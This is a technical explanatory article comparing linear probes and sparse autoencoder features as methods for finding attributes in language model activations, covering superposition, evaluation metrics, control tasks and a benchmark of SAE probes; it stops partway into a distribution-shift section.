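# Linear probes and sparse autoencoder features compared as ways to find attributes in neural networks

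## What probes and sparse autoencoders are

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods for finding out what a neural network represents about its input. Both belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, and researchers apply them mainly to large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. When such a model processes a sentence about Lyon, it computes thousands of unlabeled numbers, which may encode the fact that Lyon is in France. A probe is a simple classifier that the researcher trains on examples with known answers (French city or not) to predict the answer from these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without any such answers, to break the numbers down into a large set of components. The researcher then searches the set for a component that responds to French cities.

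### Activations and directions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector of d numbers, with d usually in the thousands. Nearly all of these models are transformers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer updates it by addition:

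x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part processes each token by itself. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token.

An attribute is a property of the input or of something it mentions, such as its language, its sentiment or the country a city lies in. Most work on the subject assumes that networks represent attributes as directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as the sum z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the fixed direction for attribute i and zᵢ is the strength of that attribute in the input. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands close to "Paris". The architecture of networks is another reason to expect directions,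 because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick up anything that lies along a direction in a single step.

This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, contains two claims that people often conflate. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the vector along which a model writes an attribute (the representation vector) from the vector that recovers it by a dot product (the probe vector). In their example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet two probe vectors recover both attributes perfectly, because the cat probe is perpendicular to the happy representation and the happy probe is perpendicular to the cat representation. A direction that recovers an attribute well may therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

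### Linear probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper of 2016, introduced the linear classifier probe (2016) as a tool for looking at a network layer by layer, and found that classes became easier to separate with a plane as the layers went deeper. The standard version today is logistic regression. For an activation x, the probe computes

p(attribute present) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

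Training picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then measures the probe's performance on examples held out from training. The probe divides the space in two with a plane, and w, the vector perpendicular to that plane, is the probe's direction for the attribute. A probe that uses all d dimensions is called dense.

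A simpler method, the difference-in-means probe (also called mass-mean probing), needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples (μ¹) and of the negative examples (μ⁰), then takes the difference θ = μ¹ − μ⁰. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this probe to classify a sentence as grammatical when its activation x satisfies θ·x > 0. The decision boundary passes through the origin, so this rule suits activations centred near zero.

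*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed mass-mean probing for true and false statements and reported that it identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate probes, mass-mean probes did reasonably well, and small neural networks did worse. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, so the steady rise with depth seen in 2016 does not hold everywhere.

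With either method, the choice of negative examples determines what the probe learns. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only people's names, a detector of political content in general will also score well. If the negatives are random tokens, a detector of people in general will too. When a text has many tokens, the researcher must also either choose one token or combine several (pooling). If activations are averaged over a French sentence, for instance, the researcher can't tell a component that responds to French nouns from one that responds to French verbs.

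### Superposition

Some attributes have their own neuron, a single entry in the feed-forward part of a layer. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more attributes than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect in a tiny network with five attributes and two dimensions. When all the attributes were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored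 all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active attribute looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare attributes seldom interfere because they seldom occur together.

A dense probe can handle superposition because it can weigh all the dimensions at once. Inspecting neurons one by one fails under superposition, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

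### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations out of a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions. Each entry is a latent, and each latent has a direction and, on every token, an activation value of its own. The encoder computes those values and the decoder adds up the directions:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

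‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance trains the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately, and the sum, known as the L1 penalty, trains it to use few latents at a time. L0, the average number of latents active per token, measures the resulting sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active along with those that ought not, so the SAE underestimates how strongly an attribute is present. Much of the later design work has gone into avoiding this. The main variants are:

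- ReLU SAEs, the form just described, which keep every positive value and get their sparsity from the L1 penalty.
- TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and need no penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, which zero each latent below a learned threshold of its own and penalise L0 directly.
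- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which train nested dictionaries together, so that the earliest latents must rebuild the activation without help from the later ones.

The Matryoshka design addresses an important problem for anyone looking for one latent per attribute. In a dictionary of 300 latents, trained on a small model of children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because another latent responded to that name alone. This effect, called feature absorption, saves an active latent, which the sparsity penalty rewards, but the general latent then misses some of the cases it should cover. In feature splitting, the general latent disappears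 altogether, so that "punctuation", for example, is represented only by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

Large dictionaries also contain dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were ever active, though they reduced the share of dead latents in their own largest SAE to 7%.

Nobody can describe millions of latents by hand, so language models write the descriptions. Researchers usually collect passages on which a latent is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. The answers can be too broad. Gao and colleagues report a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring method gave more weight to catching the active cases than to excluding the inactive ones. A description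 is therefore a guess, and a latent described as "French cities" may not track French cities.

### From one latent to a dense probe

Labelled data offers a more reliable way to match latents with attributes. A k-sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k latents, or k neurons. It tests a single unit when k = 1 and approaches a dense probe as k grows. Gao and colleagues used the strictest version, k = 1, on 61 labelled datasets. They fitted a logistic regression to each latent separately and kept the best one for each dataset.

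Beyond k = 1 the number of possible combinations explodes, and researchers fall back on a rule of thumb. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, score each latent by

sᵢ = | mean of fᵢ over positive examples − mean of fᵢ over negative examples |

The sparse autoencoder probes are logistic regressions trained on the k latents with the highest scores, with k = 16 for probes that a person can still inspect and k = 128 for performance. Choosing latents by score takes little compute, but it also selects some that merely happen to differ between the two classes. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight latents included one described as "mentions of living rooms" and another described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

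Other selection rules can give different results. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared the mean-difference rule with one that trains an L1-penalised logistic regression on the whole vector and keeps the units with the largest weights. The regression rule did better at small k, and the mean-difference rule generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) ranked latents by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On synthetic data, this ranking came close to the best result of an exhaustive search but used more latents. A poor result at small k can therefore come from the selection rule as well as from the dictionary.

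### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations consist of three numbers and store four attributes: "in France" along (1, 1, 1), "national capital" along (1, −1, −1), "seaport" along (−1, 1, −1) and "ski slopes" along (−1, −1, 1). These directions point to the corners of a tetrahedron, one of the arrangements that appeared in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each attribute that applies to a city has strength 3. Lyon has only the first attribute, so its activation is (3, 3, 3). Paris has the first two, so its activation is (3, 3, 3) + (3, −3, −3) = (6, 0, 0).

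Suppose also that an SAE has learned these four directions. Its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, divides each product by 3 and sets negative results to zero.

| Place | In France | Activation | Latents 1 to 4 | Difference-in-means score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | yes | (3, 3, 3) | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 30 |
| Paris | yes | (6, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 24 |
| Marseille | yes | (0, 6, 0) | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 24 |
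| Rome | no | (3, −3, −3) | 0, 3, 0, 0 | −6 |
| Naples | no | (−3, 3, −3) | 0, 0, 3, 0 | −6 |
| Innsbruck | no | (−3, −3, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 3 | −18 |

None of the three raw dimensions separates the French places from the others. On the first, for example, Rome has 3 and Marseille has 0. Latent 1 does separate them, since it is at least 2 for each French place and 0 for the others. L0, the average number of active latents per place, is 8/6, or about 1.3. The copy is imperfect when a place has two attributes, because their directions interfere. The decoder turns the latents of Paris into (4, 0, 0) instead of (6, 0, 0), a squared error of 4.

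The selection rule gives the latents scores of about 2.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1. With k = 1 it selects latent 1, the correct choice. With k = 2 it also selects the ski latent, but only because the one ski town among the six is Austrian.

The difference-in-means probe has a similar weakness. The class means are (3, 3, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), so θ = (4, 4, 2). This direction separates the six places without error, but it is tilted away from the true direction, (1, 1, 1). Chamonix, a French ski town outside the sample, has the activation (0, 0, 6) and scores 12, half of Paris's score.

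### What each method is told in advance

The probe in the example was trained on labels for "in France", so it only had to find a direction that fits them. The SAE was trained before anyone named the attribute. If its four latents had represented other properties, the search would have found no match, while the probe would have scored exactly the same. A matching latent is therefore more surprising than a successful probe. A missing latent is weaker evidence about the model than a failed probe, because the SAE may have missed the attribute.

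Selecting SAE latents for a given attribute also takes labels, so a k-sparse probe on latents is a supervised classifier with an unsupervised first stage. An SAE trains on billions of activations from ordinary text, whereas the grammaticality probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* needed 1,600 sentences each. Detecting one known attribute therefore takes far less training with a probe. If the aim is to discover attributes that no one thought to label, a probe has nothing to train on, and the extra training for an SAE may be worthwhile.

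### Three questions to keep apart

Researchers can ask whether a classifier can read an attribute out of an activation, whether one unit represents it, and whether the model uses it. Each question needs its own kind of evidence, but researchers often take an answer to one as an answer to another.

High accuracy on held-out examples suggests that a probe can read an attribute from a network's activations, but the probe may be detecting something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) showed that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary to it. Testing on new examples from the same dataset will not reveal this problem, because the same correlations appear in them.

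To learn whether one unit carries the attribute, a researcher can run the test with k = 1 and look at the errors. If the unit activates on nearly all the positive cases but also on many negative ones, Gurnee and colleagues infer that it is polysemantic or represents something broader. If it is almost always right when active but misses many cases, they infer that it probably represents something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French. Even a highly accurate dense probe cannot show whether a single unit carries the attribute.

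It is hardest to show that the model uses an attribute. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation, because the probe's score measures information in the activation that later layers may ignore. He describes an experiment that trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, removed their directions from the activations, and compared the damage to the model's own task with the probes' accuracy. The conclusion was that probes do not always identify what the model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test. An intervention changes the activation in the running model and records the effect on the output. An interchange intervention, for example, replaces part of the activation with the value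 it takes on another input. SAE latents need the same test. SAE training does not use the model's output, so a latent may reflect a pattern in the text that plays no part in the model's predictions.

Bricken and colleagues tested one latent in all these ways. It responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% at high activation values. It missed some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The researchers chose this latent because a set of characters defines Arabic script exactly. For most of their latents, such as those for text about fantasy games, they had no comparable definition to check against.

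## What a classification score measures

The 81% reported for the Arabic-script latent is its precision, the share of the text it activated on that was Arabic. Precision doesn't measure how much Arabic text the latent missed. Most comparisons of probes with latents rely on classification scores like this one, and the choice of score can determine which method ranks higher.

### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

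A yes-or-no detector produces four counts. True positives (TP) are positive examples that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are positive examples that it misses. False positives (FP) are negative examples that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are the rest. Four common measures combine these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / all examples

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

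F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. AUC uses the detector's scores directly, without first turning them into yes-or-no answers. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing therefore gives 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts have some attribute. An SAE latent is active on 60 of those 100 texts and on 20 others. A probe, at its threshold, flags 90 of the 100 and 99 others. A third detector labels every text as lacking the attribute.

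| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 99.4% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | about 0.80 |
| Probe | 98.9% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.62 | at least 0.89 |
| Always no | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The latent has the highest accuracy and the probe has the lowest, below that of a detector that labels every text negative. The latent also has the higher F1, but the probe has higher recall and AUC. The probe's AUC is at least 0.89, because in 0.90 × 0.99 of all pairs of a positive and a negative text, the positive scores above the probe's threshold and the negative below it. The latent's AUC is only about 0.80, because its value is zero on 40 positives and 9,880 negatives, which leaves them tied. Using its exact activation values would hardly raise its AUC, because they only reorder the 80 texts on which it is active.

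Both rankings are valid, and whether the latent or the probe is better depends on how much a missed positive matters. Someone who checks every flagged text by hand would read 80 texts to find 60 positives with the latent, or 189 texts to find 90 with the probe.

### Threshold and class balance

The probe's F1 depends on the threshold chosen. If a stricter threshold gave 70 true positives and 15 false positives, the probe's F1 would rise to 0.76 and exceed the latent's. A latent has a natural threshold at zero, but that may not be the best one either. The Arabic latent, for example, was more precise at high activation values.

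Kantamneni and colleagues report AUC so that their results do not depend on a threshold. But anyone who uses a detector has to set a threshold, and it may not suit new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests and found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

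Class balance matters just as much. If half the test texts are positive and the latent and the probe in the example keep the same rates of hits and false alarms, the probe scores higher on both accuracy (94.5% to 79.9%) and F1 (0.94 to 0.75). Recall and AUC stay the same because they do not depend on the proportion of positives. The probe's precision rises from 0.48 to 0.99, so a test on balanced classes is a poor guide to false alarms when the attribute is rare. A high AUC does not rule out false alarms either, since more than half of the probe's alarms in the original 10,000 texts were false.

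### Which activations the detector reads

Kantamneni and colleagues read only the activation of a text's last token, since the rest of the text precedes it. But a latent that is active on the words "living room" in the middle of a sentence may be inactive at the final full stop. Pooling over all tokens, for instance by taking the latent's highest value, catches such cases but also accumulates false positives. If a latent is wrongly active on one token in 10,000, independently of the others, taking the highest value flags about 1% of negative texts with 100 tokens and about 10% of those with 1,000. The choice between the last token and pooling can also affect how latents compare with dense probes.

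Researchers also choose which layer to probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, where their ordinary probes did best. This makes the baseline strong, but the SAE probes might have done better at another layer.

Low scores can mislead as much as high ones. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's performance depends on the geometry of the activations, the number of examples and the fraction of inputs that contain evidence of the attribute. The last factor alone can cap the score. If only 20% of the positive texts contain evidence, a probe that ranks all of those above every negative and guesses on the rest reaches an AUC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this score that the network barely represents the attribute.

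### Picking the best of thousands

Searching a dictionary for a matching latent involves testing thousands of candidates, and some match by chance. If 16,384 latents switch on and off at random across 20 texts, half of them positive, about three latents on average will agree with the labels on at least 18 texts, an accuracy of 90% or more. On new texts, those latents would be right half the time. With 1,000 texts instead of 20, the best latent would reach only about 56%.

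The remedy is to make choices using one set of texts and report the score on another. Kantamneni and colleagues pick latents on training data, choose among probing methods on validation data and report the AUC on a separate test set. They warn that picking the best of many SAE probes by test AUC could make SAE probes appear to have an advantage they don't have. In a preliminary step, however, they compared SAEs by average test AUC and chose those with the largest L0, which if anything favours the SAEs.

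Researchers outside interpretability have measured how much selecting a model on test data raises its score. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared the best test score among a set of candidate models with the test score of the model that did best on validation data, using 58 classification datasets. The difference was 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with two candidates and 0.27 with 80, about a fifth of the theoretical bound. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found an average gain of 0.013 AUC over 2,047 datasets, and the gain did not detectably grow between one candidate and 11. Both papers attribute the small effect to errors that the candidates share. The latents of a dictionary are far more numerous and respond to thousands of different things, so they probably share fewer errors. The gain could well be larger for latents, especially on small datasets.

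Rankings of whole methods have the same bias, because the top entry on a leaderboard is usually lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured this bias by ranking entries on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half, over 200 random splits. A leaderboard built on half the tasks has about √2 times the bias of the full one. Scores also vary between repeated runs, which adds noise even to a fair selection.

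### Control tasks

A high score may be due to the probe rather than the network, even on separate test data. Activations usually reveal which word the network is processing, so a flexible probe can memorise a label for each word. Most words in the test set also occur in the training set, so the memorised labels work on the test set too.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. In the real task, probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or adjective, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition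 every time. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by memorising them.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that it found anything in ELMo that the linear probe missed. It also made errors that the linear probe mostly avoided, such as tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because of the final "s". But even the linear probe memorised most of the random tags.

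Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading an attribute from the activations and learning the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the attribute T and the activation R:

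I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the attribute, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the best probe gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no reason to prefer a simple probe. Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that its ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

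Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their argument. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations cannot contain more information about the attribute than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they contain exactly as much, and a perfect probe would tell researchers only about language, not about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information. This is a reason to use linear probes and single latents after all, because their limits make them tests of whether the information is easy to extract.

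In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) used the same mathematics to defend the original distinction. A probe's expected loss is H(T) − I(T; R) + KL, where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. They also report that selectivity agrees closely with an alternative control from Pimentel and colleagues, which removes information from the activations instead of randomising the labels. The evidence for this is weak, because the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages.

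A more practical objection, from *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022), is that selectivity partly reflects how well the network preserves the identity of words. A neural-network probe learned 69.58% of the random tags from GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) but only 45.71% from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, changing the network would not have changed the result.

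A copy of the network with random weights is also a baseline, since any accuracy above it must come from training. The same probe reached 94.01% on the real tags with trained GPT-2 and 47.89% with the random copy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, however, reached 96.3% on a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Keeping those vectors probably explains much of the difference. A comparison with a "random network" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which parts are random.

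The two kinds of control can give conflicting results for the same probe. Li and colleagues tested a probe that queries GPT-2 through a trained prompt. It had the lowest selectivity of their three probes, but on the random copy it scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

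In the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block. Each label in the next block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat with larger blocks until every label has been sent. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels.

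Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Each takes one bit to encode while the probe does no better than chance, and about 0.15 bits once the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. If the probe reaches this level after 100 labels, the total is about 237 bits. If it needs 800 labels, the total is about 830 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger neural-network probe. On ELMo's word vectors, below its first layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code took 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from random networks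 more clearly than accuracy does. In a second experiment, accuracy on ELMo's first layer was 97.8%, compared with 95.7% when the layers above the word vectors were random. The online code took 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

### Choosing a suitable control

In his review, Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, because they measure the memorisation of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. For sentences, he points to control datasets, in which the property never varies. A network trained on such a dataset has no use for the property, yet in the experiment he describes, a probe could still predict it. He also advises researchers to report lower and upper bounds, because a score of 87.8 means little alone. The lower bound can come from a majority-class guess, and the upper bound from human performance or a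 model trained directly on the task.

Control tasks can test for shortcuts other than word identity if the researcher knows which shortcut to suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

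A probe can be highly selective and still detect an attribute that is only correlated with the target. For example, a probe for politicians that really detects people in general would fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode the target attribute than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, suggests. Testing on random labels can show that a probe memorises, but finding a correlated attribute requires better negative examples, such as people who are not politicians.

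### Which problems affect single latents

Threshold, class balance, pooling, layer and correlated attributes affect the scores of latents in the same way as those of probes. Memorisation is much less of a concern with a single latent, because its classifier has only a weight and an offset, far too few parameters to store a vocabulary.

Picking the best latent from many can produce a high score by chance, and description length can account for this. Naming one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits. In the example with 20 texts, recording the labels without a model takes 20 bits. A latent that is right on 18 of them reduces this to about 9.4 bits, but naming the latent brings the total to 23.4. Because this is more than 20 bits, the 90% accuracy is no evidence of a match. A simpler check is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search and see how well the best latent does.

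Random baselines apply to latents too, and either of two networks can be randomised. The first is the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models (a family of open language models) and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for reconstruction and automatic descriptions. Classification scores distinguish trained models from random ones better. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, SAEs from a trained Pythia model did significantly better on sparse probing than SAEs from a random one. Ordinary probes on the same tasks reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one, which means that much of the accuracy did not depend on training the language model.

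*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of an SAE at random values and runs the usual tests on it, including sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests SAEs with random weights and an SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled among its latents. Shuffling leaves every latent's activation values unchanged, so it cannot change a classification score. A latent can therefore classify perfectly and still have the wrong decoder direction, an error that would appear only when a researcher used that direction to change the model's activations.

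## Classification tests on many labelled datasets

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds activations, but accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that its latents are useful for anything else. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared probes trained on latents with probes trained on raw activations across 113 labelled datasets. They hypothesised that latents would help most when labels were scarce or unreliable, because choosing a few meaningful latents should then be easier than fitting a direction in thousands of dimensions.

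### The datasets and the classifiers

Each dataset consists of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy, such as whether the phrase "living room" occurs or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others are hard for any classifier, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. The test sets contain at least 100 examples each, and 1,945 on average.

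The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Five baseline methods received the raw activation of the last token at layer 20:

- logistic regression with a penalty on large weights
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples
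- XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three hidden layers

Each baseline had ten possible settings. The last three baselines can also fit curved boundaries between the classes, so the SAE probes were compared with more than linear probes. But logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC.

Each of the six SAE probes drew on one of three dictionaries, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million entries, and used the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences. In preliminary tests, dictionary size hardly mattered, and the largest dictionary did not, on average, contain noticeably better matches for these attributes than the smallest.

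### What SAE probes add to the other methods

A researcher who needs a probe doesn't know which method will do best on new texts, so the sensible choice is the one with the highest validation AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice twice, with and without SAE probes among the options. They call the test a "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow:

gain = test AUC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes − test AUC of the method chosen from baselines alone

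The gain is zero on datasets where a baseline still has the highest validation AUC, and it can be negative on others. Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.95 on validation data and 0.94 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.96 and 0.92. Switching to the SAE probe because of its higher validation AUC lowers the test AUC by 0.02.

Any of the six extra candidates could be selected because of a lucky validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against the SAE probes. When they compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly, the SAE probe still did worse on average. The test is also demanding because an SAE probe that tied with logistic regression on all 113 datasets would have a gain of zero, even though its latents contained everything needed for the task.

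### Ordinary and difficult conditions

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced training examples) | Choice with and without SAE probes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
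| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Lower AUC on average |
| Distribution shift | Eight altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often lower AUC |

In the difficult conditions, the selection step chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but tie-breaking inflated this number. With very few training examples, several methods often had a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. At the smallest sizes, the test was therefore close to a direct comparison between SAE probes and baselines. The SAE probes still brought no average gain, which is fairly strong evidence that latents do not make up for a lack of labels.

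In the tests with label noise, the validation labels were noisy too, so Kantamneni and colleagues could not use them to choose a method. They instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary, and tested both on correct labels. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average. A researcher with unreliable labels could not easily tell in advance which datasets would favour the SAE probe.

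The replication on Llama-3.1-8B used layer 16 and one TopK SAE with about 128,000 latents. It covered every condition except distribution shift. SAE probes did noticeably better on a few Llama datasets, which had not happened with Gemma, but again there was no overall gain.

The researchers also tested eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B to see whether a better design might change the outcome. Under ordinary conditions, probes using 16 latents performed slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

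### A "living room" latent that fails in French

In the distribution-shift test, the researchers trained probes on the ordinary data and tested each on 300 altered examples. They translated the texts of three phrase-detection tasks into other languages. In three tasks about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two test sets were existing, harder versions of a grammar task and a logical-inference task.

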